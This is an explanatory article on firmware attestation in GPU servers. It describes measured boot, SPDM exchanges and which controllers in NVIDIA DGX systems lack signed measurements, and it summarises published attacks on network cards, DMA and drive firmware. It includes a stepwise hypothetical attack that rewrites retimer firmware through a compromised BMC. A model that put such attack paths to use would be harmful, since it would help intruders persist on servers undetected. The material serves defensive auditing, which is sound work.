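# Unmeasured microcontrollers and peripheral firmware in GPU servers

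## Firmware measurement and attestation in a server

A GPU server is a computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), with one or more central processors that start and direct them. It also contains many smaller programmable chips, called controllers, which turn on the power in the right order, set voltages, run fans, repeat signals between boards and move network traffic. Each controller manages one part of the server and runs its own firmware or a configuration loaded into it. Attestation is the procedure by which a server reports what firmware it runs, in a form that an outsider can check. It covers only some controllers. An attacker who rewrites the firmware or configuration of a controller that attestation misses may keep access to the machine even after the owner reinstalls the operating system.

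*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power goes off. The main processors have boot firmware, often called BIOS or UEFI, which starts the machine and hands over to the operating system. Peripheral firmware is the code or configuration that any other component uses. According to Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017), a system may have tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware.

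Where firmware is stored affects who can change it. Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten. Boot firmware is usually in a flash chip on the main board, and many controllers have flash inside them. A complex programmable logic device (CPLD), a small chip whose circuits an engineer configures by loading a file, keeps that file until someone reprograms it. One-time-programmable memory consists of fuses or similar elements that the factory sets once, so it suits a key better than code that may need repair. Other components receive their code from the host (the main processors and their software) each time they start. Processor microcode updates can work this way. The boot firmware carries several microcode files and loads the one that fits the installed processor, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source code base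 for boot firmware.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer on the server's board. Operators use it to switch the server on and off, read its sensors and update its components, even when no operating system is running. It is wired to many of the server's other controllers, so nearly every account of how server firmware is installed and later checked includes it.

Regenscheid's text was a draft of NIST Special Publication 800-193, which NIST finalised in May 2018. It divides firmware defence into protection (keeping unauthorised changes out), detection (finding corrupted code or settings) and recovery (restoring a good copy).

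### Five properties of a chip's firmware

Five facts about a piece of firmware are easy to confuse: an inventory lists it, its maker signed it, a chip checks it at boot, something measured it, and a device attests it.

An inventory entry gives a part's name and usually a version number, and involves no cryptography. A power supply with its own microcontroller can therefore appear in the inventory with its make, model and version even if its update routine accepts any file of the right format. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) describes a design for OpenBMC, an open-source software stack for BMCs, in which inventory records list the server's parts and separate integrity records hold device certificates and measurements.

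Signed firmware carries a cryptographic signature that anyone with the maker's public key can use to confirm that the file came from the maker unaltered. The signature has no effect unless a chip checks it, and the protection depends on which chip does. For example, a fan controller may have no cryptography of its own. The operator sends the maker's signed update file to the BMC, which checks the signature before writing the contents into the fan controller over an internal bus. The fan controller accepts any code written to it, so someone who takes over the BMC, or reaches the bus by another path, can write different code, which the controller will run unchecked at the next power-on.

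Regenscheid calls a chip that depends on another in this way a symbiont device, and its helper a host device. The draft guidelines allow this as long as the host device itself meets the guidelines for any function it provides to the symbiont. They do not require trust in a BMC that only delivers the file to a chip that does its own checking.

In a boot-time check, unchangeable code inside the chip, or a guard chip beside it, verifies the firmware each time the power comes on. This stops code that slipped past the update check from starting. The check still accepts anything signed with the maker's stolen key, and it accepts old firmware with a known flaw unless something also compares version numbers. It also may not leave a record. For example, Intel's Boot Guard, which verifies the first block of boot firmware on Intel processors, can run under a policy that verifies the block without measuring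 it. TianoCore describes a remedy in which later boot code records the hash that Boot Guard has already verified.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, recorded before that code runs. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. Changing even one bit of the file changes the value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. A measurement therefore identifies the exact code, whereas a signature check shows only that the code is one of the many files the maker has signed. Measurement does not block malicious firmware, which still runs after its hash is recorded.

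In attestation, a device (the attester) signs its measurements with its own key and sends them to a party that judges them (the verifier). Some components can take measurements but cannot sign them. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) from DMTF, the industry body that writes many server management standards, allows for such components but advises caution in trusting what they return. Anything on the path between such a component and the verifier could substitute another hash. A controller is unmeasured if its running code or configuration appears in no signed measurement that a verifier receives, even if the controller hashes its own code.

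A chip does not have to implement the properties in a fixed order. For example, a device can attest firmware that nobody signed, and a controller may refuse all unsigned code at boot without reporting anything.

### Measured boot, step by step

Measured boot is the established way to record what the main processors run. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a typical set of 24 registers called platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of them. It can only *extend* the register, which means combining the old value with a new input:

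new value = Hash(old value || input)

The two bars mean that the second item is appended to the first, and the input is itself the hash of whatever the software is measuring. Suppose the boot firmware comes in two blocks, A and B, the register starts at zero, and the hash function is SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes.

- **Stage one.** The root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code on which everything later rests, computes a = Hash(A). It extends the register to R1 = Hash(0 || a) and then starts A.
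- **Stage two.** Block A computes b = Hash(B), extends the register to R2 = Hash(R1 || b) and starts B.

Suppose an attacker replaces A with A′. The root of trust hashes A′ before A′ runs, so the register already holds R1′ = Hash(0 || a′) when the attacker's code starts. That code can extend the register with b, as if it had loaded the genuine B, but the result is Hash(R1′ || b), which differs from R2. To produce R2, it would need an input x for which Hash(R1′ || x) = R2, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one. If the attacker changes only B, the genuine A records the change. Each stage measures the next, but the root of trust runs first, so no earlier stage measures it.

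A verifier can learn very little from one 32-byte value about what went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log with an entry for every extension. Even an ordinary Linux machine can produce a long log, such as the one in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, in which 136 entries went into the registers. The TPM signs the register values, and the verifier replays the log through the formula to check whether the results match. The verifier then compares the entries with a manifest of known-good hashes, as TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes. These known-good hashes are called reference values.

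The log may not cover all of a peripheral's firmware. A network card often carries both an expansion ROM, which the host processor runs during boot, and firmware for its own microcontroller. The boot firmware routinely measures the expansion ROM, but the microcontroller's firmware enters the log only if the host requests a measurement from the card and records the reply. A clean entry for the ROM therefore gives no information about the microcontroller. Some entries are not hashes of code. For example, EDK II records the version identifier of its first-stage firmware by measuring a text string. The registers also leave out values that change between boots, such as fan speed or battery power, because no fixed reference value could match them.

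### One SPDM exchange

The usual protocol for components other than the main processors is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), maintained by DMTF. A component uses it to prove its identity and report its measurements. The version now in wide circulation is 1.4.0, published as DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). An exchange between a verifier and a component such as a network card runs as follows.

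1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on algorithms, and the card declares which optional functions it supports.
2. The verifier fetches the card's certificate chain, a series of signed statements that leads from the card's public key up to a root certificate, normally its maker's. It checks each signature and confirms that it already trusts the root.
3. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used once. The card signs a reply that covers the nonce. Anyone can copy a certificate chain, but only a holder of the matching private key can produce this signature, and the nonce rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
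4. The verifier requests measurements, with a new nonce, and the card returns them under its signature. They can cover configuration as well as code, including whether someone has opened the card's debugging access since the last reset.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values.

DMTF's protocol does not specify where those reference values come from. In practice, the maker has to publish a hash for every release, and the verifier has to obtain the list through a route it trusts. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a file format for such lists for PC boot firmware. A verifier with no list can store the first hash it receives and check for changes, which would expose later tampering but not firmware that was already bad when the server arrived.

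A component that supports SPDM may not be able to report measurements of its firmware. Ponnuru's *Platform Security* (2020) explains that version 1.0 of the protocol required components to implement the opening negotiation but made certificates, challenges and measurements optional. A component's declared capabilities show whether it offers no measurements, unsigned ones or signed ones. Another flag shows whether it can hash its firmware afresh on request or may return values computed at its last reset. If it returns old values, the nonce proves that the signature is new, but the hash may be months old and would miss an attack on the running code since the reset.

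The verifier is often outside the server and communicates with the server's components through the BMC. In Sun's design, the BMC finds the components that support SPDM, collects their certificates and fetches signed measurements when a client requests them. It can detect SPDM support automatically on one kind of management connection. For devices it reaches over PCIe, the server's main expansion bus, someone has to supply a list of device types. The BMC would not query a device whose type is not on the list, even if the device could attest.

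The BMC need not be trustworthy for attestation. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), a draft for the Open Compute Project, whose members share data-centre hardware designs, describes an arrangement in which the BMC only forwards challenges and signed replies. A compromised BMC could then block a reply but not forge one. The draft also allows a root of trust on the main board to check the measurements itself and hold a failing device in reset. A BMC that took on that job would have to meet the same security standard as a dedicated chip.

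### Reports from firmware that an attacker has replaced

When a BMC requests a version number from a controller, the controller's firmware generates the reply. An attacker who has replaced that firmware can easily make it return the version listed in the inventory, so a matching version number is no evidence of whether the firmware is original or replaced.

Replacing the version string with a hash does not help by itself, because the attacker's code can store the hash of the genuine firmware and return it. A signature does not help either if the suspect code can use the signing key. The code can then sign the false hash, and the checks of the certificate, the nonce and the reference values will all pass.

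The report is evidence only if the attacker cannot replace the component that measures the firmware and controls the signing key. In one such arrangement, which SPDM has allowed since version 1.2, unchangeable code in the chip hashes the firmware, creates a new key pair for it, and uses the permanent device key to certify the new public key together with the hash. The code then blocks access to the device key and starts the firmware. Altered firmware can still sign false reports, but the certificate for its key contains the hash of the altered firmware. DMTF therefore advises that only hardware, unchangeable code or a similarly protected layer should have access to the device's private key. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, is intended to give chip makers a ready-made component for this purpose that they can build into their own products.

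Nothing else checks the root of trust. Regenscheid defines a root of trust partly by the fact that nobody can detect its misbehaviour, and DMTF likewise describes a compromise of the code that SPDM relies on as "undetectable". The guarantee also depends on the signing key staying secret. An attacker with physical possession of the chip can send it repeated challenges and try to work out the key from its power draw or other physical traces while it signs.

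Another chip can sometimes read a controller's flash and hash the contents. The measurement then does not rely on the controller's own report, provided that the read bypasses the controller's firmware, which could return a clean copy instead of the actual contents. A controller with a single block of rewritable memory, no immutable first boot stage and no protected key cannot produce reliable evidence about itself, so a hash it reports is no more trustworthy than its version string.

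## Which controllers in a GPU server go unmeasured

NVIDIA builds the DGX H100 as a complete server and publishes a list of its firmware, so an outsider can go through the machine part by part. The server has two main trays. The motherboard tray carries the CPUs and the host BMC. The GPU tray carries eight H100 GPUs, the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, and its own BMC, which NVIDIA calls the HMC.

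NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, released in July 2026, contains the newest parts list. For the motherboard tray, it lists the boot firmware, the host BMC, two CPLDs, power supplies from two makers, Broadcom PCIe switches, Astera Labs retimers, Intel network adapters, solid-state drives and a TPM. A retimer is a chip that recovers the data from a PCIe signal and retransmits it. For the GPU tray, the guide lists the GPUs, the NVSwitches, the HMC, an FPGA (a programmable logic chip like a CPLD, but larger), another PCIe switch and more retimers. The Delta power supply runs three firmware images, which NVIDIA labels primary, secondary and community.

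The list includes no voltage regulators, although every processor and GPU depends on them. It also omits the ConnectX-7 network cards, which NVIDIA (2024) included in an earlier edition. The current *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still has a chapter on updating those cards, so a part missing from the list can still have rewritable firmware.

Some of this firmware rarely changes. The retimers on both trays and the PCIe switches on the motherboard tray have the same version numbers in July 2026 as in April 2024. NVIDIA or the chip makers could have covered more than two years of releases by publishing one known-good hash for each of these chips, so the work of maintaining reference values does not explain why a verifier would lack them.

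The host BMC updates the firmware of most parts in the motherboard tray. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the operator uploads one bundle, and the BMC writes its contents to the boot flash, the retimers, the PCIe switches, the power supplies and both CPLDs.

### The parts with an external root of trust

NVIDIA puts a guard chip, called an external root of trust (ERoT), beside some parts. The 2026 parts list has entries for the host BMC's ERoT and the boot firmware's, but only a single "ERoT" row for the whole GPU tray. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* includes a more detailed sample inventory from a DGX H100, in which 17 of the 66 entries are ERoTs. The host BMC, the boot firmware, the HMC, the FPGA and the GPU tray's PCIe switch have one each, as do all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches.

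NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes what such a chip reports in a newer product, the switch tray of the GB200 rack. The ERoT returns 64 entries, some unused. They include hashes of the ERoT's own running firmware, both stored copies of the guarded part's firmware, and the copy that the part booted. Other entries cover the fuses that block old versions, the keys NVIDIA has revoked, and the number of times someone has installed a debugging token. NVIDIA publishes reference values for the entries that should be the same on every unit, but not for serial numbers or build dates.

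An ERoT measures only itself and the one part it guards, and none of the 64 entries describes a third chip. The ERoT beside a GPU therefore provides no information about the retimer on the same tray. The DGX H100's 17 ERoTs cover 17 parts, and covering the rest would require either another guard chip for each part or a guard chip that can read several parts.

A verifier also has to receive the measurements. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ERoT among the devices that support SPDM over the server's management connections, and on the GB200 switch tray a client can fetch the results from the BMC. It is less clear whether a DGX owner can do the same. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists what the DGX B200, a later model, offers through Redfish, DMTF's web interface for managing servers. The list includes inventories, sensors, logs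 and power control but no attestation function. The host BMC or the HMC might offer one that the list omits, so the route on a DGX is unknown.

GPUs have their own documented measurement process. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the steps for an H100. The driver passes the verifier's request to a processor on the GPU, following the usual SPDM exchange. The signed measurements cover the driver and the GPU's firmware (VBIOS).

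This route also shows why a missing ERoT does not prove that a part is unmeasured. Another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, describes how an H100 starts. The ERoT, "if present", authenticates and loads the firmware of the GPU's first-stage processor. That processor's own boot ROM then authenticates the firmware again, so an H100 on a board without an ERoT would still have a root of trust inside the chip. The same could be true of a PCIe switch or a retimer, but only the chip maker's documents or a test could show whether it is.

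### Results for the DGX H100

The table combines the 2026 parts list with the sample inventory. "Version only" means NVIDIA's documents show the part returning a version string and describe no signed measurement. The part could still have an attestation function that NVIDIA has not described.

| Part | Inventory entries | ERoT | Signed measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | Yes | Documented, from the GPU itself |
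| Boot firmware | 1 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown; the TPM offers a second route |
| Host BMC | 1 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown |
| HMC | 1 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown |
| FPGA | 1 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown |
| NVSwitches | 4 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown |
| PCIe switch, GPU tray | 1 | Yes | ERoT can supply one, route unknown |
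| PCIe switches, motherboard tray | 2 | No | Version only |
| Retimers, motherboard tray | 2 | No | Version only |
| Retimers, GPU tray | 8 | No | Version only |
| CPLDs | 2 | No | Version only |
| Power supplies | 6 | No | Version only |
| InfoROMs (stored board data) | 12 | No | Unknown |
| ERoTs | 17 | n/a | Each measures its own firmware |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | None | No | Documented, from the card itself |
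| Intel network adapters | None | No | Unknown |
| Solid-state drives | None | No | Unknown |
| TPM firmware | None | No | Unknown |
| FRU (part-identity data) | None | No | Unknown |
| Voltage regulators | None | No | Nothing documented, not even a version |

The inventory has 37 parts, not counting the ERoTs and the InfoROMs. NVIDIA documents a signed measurement for the 8 GPUs. Another 9 parts sit behind an ERoT that could supply one. The remaining 20 have only a version string: 10 retimers, 6 power supplies, 2 PCIe switches and 2 CPLDs.

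The 20 unmeasured parts hold at least 32 firmware images, because each of the six Delta power supplies holds three. The parts come from far fewer designs. Ten are the same retimer model and six are the same power-supply model, so adding attestation to the retimer would halve the number of unmeasured parts.

The figure of 20 could be too high, because the Broadcom switches or the Astera Labs retimers may be able to attest in ways that NVIDIA's server documents do not cover. It could also be too low, because the inventory leaves out the drives and network adapters, and neither list has an entry for voltage regulators, fan controllers or clock chips. For example, the later DGX B200 reports fan health through its Redfish interface, but NVIDIA does not list any fan firmware among that model's update targets.

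The regulators may be missing from the list because their settings are permanent, or because the settings are rewritable but arrive inside another part's package, such as the HMC's. It is also possible that the settings are rewritable but NVIDIA never updates them in the field, in which case anyone who knows the commands could change them. These possibilities carry very different risks, and the parts list does not show which is correct.

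### Hard cases for the definition

A controller is unmeasured if no signed measurement of its running code or configuration reaches a verifier. Some parts do not fit this definition neatly.

A voltage regulator that loads its settings at power-on from one-time-programmable memory, and keeps them nowhere else, is unmeasured if no signed measurement contains those settings. An attacker cannot rewrite the stored settings unless the factory left spare space in the memory. The missing measurement therefore matters less than it would for a chip with flash, provided that nobody swaps the regulator. The settings in use may still differ from the stored ones. Many regulators accept commands over PMBus, a bus built on two-wire I2C for reading and setting power devices, and a command can change the output voltage until the next power-off. A signed hash of the permanent memory would not detect that change.

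A power supply that reports its firmware version is unmeasured too. In the sample inventory, each supply returns the string 0202.0201.0202, apparently one number for each of its three firmware images. The string is unsigned. NVIDIA's update tool compares it with the version in the update package and prints "Yes" in a column headed "Up-To-Date". The tool checks only the version number, so "Yes" doesn't show that the firmware is intact, though an operator could read it that way. In the same sample, the tool also prints "Yes" for GPUs whose firmware is newer than the version in the package.

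A signed update leads to the same result if another chip checks the signature. *Security*, a chapter of NVIDIA's DGX H100 user guide, describes a feature called Secure Flash that prevents unsigned images from being installed, but it does not identify which chip checks the signature for each part. Suppose the host BMC checks it for the retimers, and an attacker finds a flaw in one of the BMC's network services.

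1. The attacker runs code in the BMC's memory and leaves its flash alone.
2. That code skips the signature check and writes a modified image to a retimer.
3. The attacker restarts the BMC, which clears the code from memory.
4. The BMC's ERoT reports the correct hash for the BMC's firmware, and the retimer runs the modified image from its next reset.

The BMC's measurement is accurate, because the BMC is running genuine firmware again. It shows that the program that checks updates is the right one, but it does not show what that program, or an intruder in its memory, wrote to other chips last month. The retimer is unmeasured even though every official update for it is signed. A version check does not reliably keep out old signed images either. DGX B200 firmware normally installs only versions newer than the current one, but the same Redfish guide documents a setting, ForceUpdate, that overrides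 this rule.

According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, a new CPLD configuration takes effect only after someone cuts mains power to the whole server; an ordinary restart is not enough. Until then, possibly for months in a busy data centre, the CPLD's flash holds the new configuration while the chip runs the old one. If another chip read the flash and signed a hash of it during that time, the verifier would receive a hash of the new configuration, not the running one. The ERoT avoids this problem for the parts it guards by reporting the stored copies and the booted copy separately.

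The twelve InfoROM entries are data stores that belong to GPUs and NVSwitches rather than controllers, but they can hold configuration. If a GPU's behaviour depends on its InfoROM contents and its signed report omits them, that part of the GPU's configuration is unmeasured even though its firmware is measured. A single "yes" beside a chip's name can hide that only part of the chip is measured.

Finally, a chip may be able to attest but still be unmeasured under the definition, because nobody requests its measurements and so no verifier receives them. Two identical DGX servers can therefore have different coverage, depending on what their operators collect. Coverage can also lapse by accident. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* includes a fix for a failure of SPDM measurements on the ConnectX-8 network chips. A verifier that skipped devices that returned nothing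 would have stopped covering those chips without alerting the operator.

### Newer servers and racks

NVIDIA's later DGX B300 has fewer guard chips and more small controllers than the earlier model. The figures below come from the sample inventories for the two models. The B300 inventory is in the B300 edition of NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*.

| | DGX H100 | DGX B300 |
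|---|---|---|
| Inventory entries | 66 | 70 |
| ERoTs | 17 | 7 |
| GPUs with an ERoT | 8 | 0 |
| Retimers | 10 | 0 |
| CPLDs | 2 | 4 |
| Power supplies | 6 | 12 |
| PCIe switches without an ERoT | 2 | 2 |
| Entries labelled "SMA" | 0 | 12 |

Most of the drop from 17 ERoTs to 7 comes from the eight GPUs, which probably rely on a root of trust inside the chip, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean less coverage. The ConnectX network chips also have no ERoT in the inventory, but NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* confirms that they attest through SPDM.

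Among the small controllers, the B300 has no retimers, which removes ten of the 20 parts on the H100's list. But it has twice as many CPLDs and power supplies as the H100. It also has twelve entries labelled "SMA", eight for the GPU modules and four for the network chips, which NVIDIA does not explain in its listing. If the GPUs do attest for themselves, 30 parts of the B300 have a version string and no documented measurement.

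For the GB200, a rack-scale system, the documents allow a firmer conclusion about one part. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* gives each rack 18 compute trays, 9 NVLink switch trays and 8 power shelves. NVIDIA has published tables of every entity that attests on the switch tray, together with what each one measures:

- **ERoTs:** the BMC's image, the FPGA's configuration, the processor's boot firmware and the NVSwitch firmware.
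- **TPM:** the operating system's bootloaders and some boot settings.

The tray also has a CPLD, which is listed in the firmware inventory in NVIDIA's manual for the switch's BMC. The attestation tables are meant to be complete, so the CPLD's absence from them is good evidence that it is unmeasured. According to the manual, the CPLD is also the only component that does not return a meaningful version, so an operator cannot get a usable version number for it by querying the BMC.

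That CPLD's firmware is also an example of firmware that is signed but not measured. The name of its update package in NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* ends in "prod-signed", which suggests that NVIDIA signs the package. It is unclear from the name which chip checks the signature, or whether any chip checks it again when the CPLD starts. A rack has nine switch trays, so it has at least nine of these CPLDs.

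The power shelves, which supply the whole rack, have their own firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists separate files for the power supplies and the PMC, the controller that manages the shelf, so operators can rewrite both. A bill of materials from NVIDIA records their versions. The attestation tables for the switch tray do not cover the shelves, so it is unknown whether anything there produces a signed measurement. The file names lack the "prod-signed" ending, but that does not show that the files are unsigned.

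NVIDIA's list of rack firmware files has no entry for cooling. A liquid-cooled rack depends on pumps, valves and leak sensors, and their controllers may come from other companies with their own update tools. A complete set of NVIDIA measurements could therefore leave out the cooling controllers, so an audit of the rack would also have to include those companies' documents.

Less is clear about Vera Rubin, the generation after GB300. NVIDIA lists its NVLink6 switch chip and ConnectX-9 network chip among the devices that support SPDM, so attestation continues for the large chips. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* divides the firmware into compute-tray and BMC-tray update packages, but this division doesn't show which parts can attest. It is unknown whether attestation covers the CPLDs and power controllers.

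Servers built around AMD's GPUs contain similar small parts. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0*, a manual for the company's servers, has separate instructions for updating the CPLD and the retimers on a universal baseboard, the type of board that carries eight accelerators in many AMD systems. These parts can be rewritten through the BMC, as in the DGX H100. Determining whether they also produce signed measurements would require attestation documents from AMD and the chip makers, because an update manual is not enough to establish this.

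## Network cards and other peripherals that run unsigned firmware

Of the peripherals that attestation misses, a network card gives an attacker the most power. Security researchers have been rewriting network card firmware since at least 2008.

A network card handles every packet on its port, so altered firmware can copy, drop or change traffic before the operating system receives it. The card also uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor. This makes networking fast, but altered firmware with unrestricted access could copy encryption keys out of memory or overwrite part of the operating system.

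The same card may carry the BMC's traffic. *LightsOut* (2026), a presentation on BMCs, describes how the BMC connects to the host's network card over a side link, and the card sorts packets by hardware address and virtual-network tag. Only the card's filter keeps the BMC's packets from the operating system, and altered firmware could ignore that filter. A separate management port avoids this problem, but where the hardware supports both arrangements, a BMC administrator can switch between them with one command.

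### How an IOMMU limits DMA

Most server processors include an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between main memory and the PCIe devices. It checks every address that a device tries to use against a table that the operating system fills in.

1. The operating system puts the packet in memory and adds that memory to the card's table. This opens a "window" for the card.
2. The operating system gives the card the window's address.
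3. The card reads the packet through the IOMMU, which would refuse an address outside an open window.
4. The card reports that it has finished, and the operating system closes the window by removing the entry.

If the operating system follows these steps exactly, a card with malicious firmware can access little beyond the packets it has to carry. In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested how closely real operating systems follow them. They programmed an FPGA board to behave as a working Intel network card, so that each operating system loaded its usual driver and opened windows for the board. The board stood in for any malicious device, including a card whose firmware someone had altered in the factory or through an update. They used nine test computers, from laptops to a machine with a server board.

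Only macOS turned on the IOMMU by default, and many of the systems did not use it at all. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 left it off despite having a formal security certification. Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 had no protection, so the board could read and change all their memory. Windows 10 Enterprise could use the IOMMU to guard a separate container for secrets, but the board could still access almost everything outside it.

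Even with the IOMMU turned on, the researchers bypassed its protection on macOS, FreeBSD and Linux within seconds of connecting the board to a vulnerable machine. One cause was that the IOMMU can only grant access to memory in whole pages of at least 4,096 bytes. A macOS packet buffer takes up 256 bytes, so giving a device access to one buffer exposes a page that has room for 16. Each buffer also begins with bookkeeping data, which can include the address of a routine that macOS runs when it has finished with the buffer. The board changed that address and obtained a command prompt with full administrator rights.

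In another test, the board read the unencrypted contents of a VPN connection that ran through a different network card. This worked because macOS used a single table for all devices and always left its packet buffers open to all of them.

Operating systems take such shortcuts partly for speed, because opening and closing a window for each packet takes processor time. The researchers estimate that a card running at 40 gigabits per second can handle up to 60 million packets a second and may need about 100 million memory operations a second in each direction. A ConnectX-7, the network card in the DGX H100, can run ten times as fast, so speed is a stronger reason to take shortcuts in a GPU server.

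Apple closed the route to the command prompt in macOS 10.12.4. Microsoft announced a new IOMMU protection for Windows in 2018, but it covered only devices attached through Thunderbolt, an external connector, so it did not protect against a card inside a server. These results all concern operating systems that are now old, and they do not show how exposed a current Linux GPU server is. Its owner would have to check that the IOMMU is on and that each device has its own table. A deeper problem probably remains, because the card and its driver must share some memory, and programmers wrote thousands of drivers on the assumption that the hardware could be trusted.

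Reading one row of memory cells very often can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes causing it from a PCIe device. An IOMMU checks addresses, so it does not block reads inside the device's permitted region, however often the device repeats them. In a test with the IOMMU on, the device sent read requests while a program on the host looked for flipped bits outside that region. The test relied on a custom driver on the host, so it is weaker evidence of what a card could do alone.

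The other study, *NICraft* (2025), used malicious network-card firmware to work out, from traces in the processor's cache, which parts of memory a program was using. The card detected when people were typing with a precision of over 96 percent, across 20 users. It could also exchange hidden messages with a program on the host, at 0.1 bits per second one way and 0.76 the other. This is fast enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 43 minutes at the slower rate. It is too slow for large files, since one gigabyte would take more than three centuries even at the faster rate.

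### Attacks on network cards, 2008 to 2010

Arrigo Triulzi's Project Maux is the oldest of the well-known attacks. Fields (2008), in *Exploiting network card firmware*, forwarded Triulzi's description to a cryptography mailing list. The target was a firewall built from an ordinary PC with two network cards, one facing the internet and the other the internal network. Firewall software on the PC's processor normally decides which packets may cross. After about two years of work, Triulzi could replace the firmware on both cards so that they passed selected packets directly to each other over the PCI bus, bypassing the firewall software. Triulzi also reported using a card to break out of a virtual machine and inject code into the host computer.

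The IOMMU controls devices' access to main memory, but a direct transfer between two devices behind the same PCIe switch may bypass it. GPU servers contain several such switches.

*Attacking network cards* (Edge, 2008) covered the work for the Linux news site LWN. Edge knew of no real attacks of this kind. One sceptical reader pointed out that the report was third-hand, and others asked which cards would accept new firmware over the network. Triulzi gave a partial answer at a conference two years later. *The Jedi Packet Trick Takes Over The Deathstar* (Thinkst, 2010), a summary of that talk, describes an attack on a theoretical firewall with two Broadcom network cards and an NVIDIA graphics card. Triulzi entered the outer network card through a remote update function, possibly left over from factory testing, then installed a remote-login server on the graphics card. From there Triulzi took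 over the inner network card and could capture, redirect and alter traffic.

These accounts give little technical detail and would be weak evidence on their own. But two French teams obtained related results on Broadcom cards in 2010 and explained their methods. Guillaume Delugré of the security firm Sogeti wrote custom firmware for a Broadcom NetXtreme card and ran it on the card, according to The Register's *Network card rootkit offers extra stealth* (2010). He used only public documents and open-source tools, so an attacker would not have needed inside help from Broadcom.

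The other team, Duflot, Perez and colleagues, worked at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. *Can you still trust your network card?* describes how they took over a NetXtreme card over the network without first controlling the computer. Their attack used a flaw in the card's support for ASF, a protocol for managing computers remotely, and it worked only on a particular card and firmware version with ASF switched on. The researchers noted that few cards supported ASF and that fewer still had it enabled.

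Once their code was running on the card, the researchers could intercept all traffic in both directions. They could also switch the computer on and off through a management bus. This worked even on Dell machines where the maker had disabled remote management, because the card was still connected to the bus and they could supply the missing function. They also used DMA to write into the memory of a Linux host, so that a specially made network message opened a remote command prompt on it.

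The vendors issued a patch. The researchers also recommended an IOMMU, a separate network for management traffic, and disabling ASF on the card as well as in the BIOS.

Neither a signature check nor a measurement at boot would have exposed the takeover itself, because the card started with its maker's genuine firmware and the injected code could stay in working memory. A signature check at boot would have helped only if the attackers had gone on to rewrite the stored firmware, which they could also do. Duflot's group later turned to detecting such a takeover, in Duflot, Perez and Morin's *What if you can't trust your network card?*

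### The Equation Group's hard-drive firmware

In the main real-world case, a highly skilled hacking group put its own code into the firmware of victims' hard drives. The security company Kaspersky exposed the group, which it called the Equation Group, in February 2015. *Perilous Peripherals* (2020), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, credits the discovery with making the industry aware of the danger.

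A drive has its own processor, whose firmware handles every request to read or write data. The operating system receives only what that firmware returns, so altered firmware can hide part of the disk. Reformatting does not remove the altered firmware, because the firmware itself carries out the format command, which clears only the data area.

The case shows that a well-funded attacker considered peripheral firmware worth the effort outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, or of whether anyone has used a network card in the same way. In response, many makers of hard drives and solid-state drives had changed their products by 2020 to accept only valid firmware, according to Eclypsium. Eclypsium does not say which makers did so or whether the drives check firmware only during an update or at every start, so a buyer would still have to ask about a particular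 drive.

### What Eclypsium found in 2020

Eclypsium looked for unsigned firmware in four other types of peripheral. The evidence is uneven because the researchers modified firmware themselves in some cases but relied on a public list of update methods for USB hubs.

| Peripheral | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Touchpad and TrackPoint, Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon | The devices did not require a signature, so software could install modified firmware | Lenovo's supplier had no way to fix the current generation |
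| Camera, HP Spectre x360 | HP's update tool installed a modified file, even for a user without administrator rights | HP was preparing an update and planned signed firmware for later cameras |
| Wi-Fi adapter, Dell XPS 15 | The Windows driver loaded a modified firmware file | Qualcomm and Microsoft each pointed elsewhere |
| USB hubs with VLI firmware | The update method used no signature | None recorded |

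Eclypsium's researchers changed the data that the camera uses to identify itself over USB. With more work, an attacker might be able to make the camera act as a keyboard and type commands, but the researchers did not do this.

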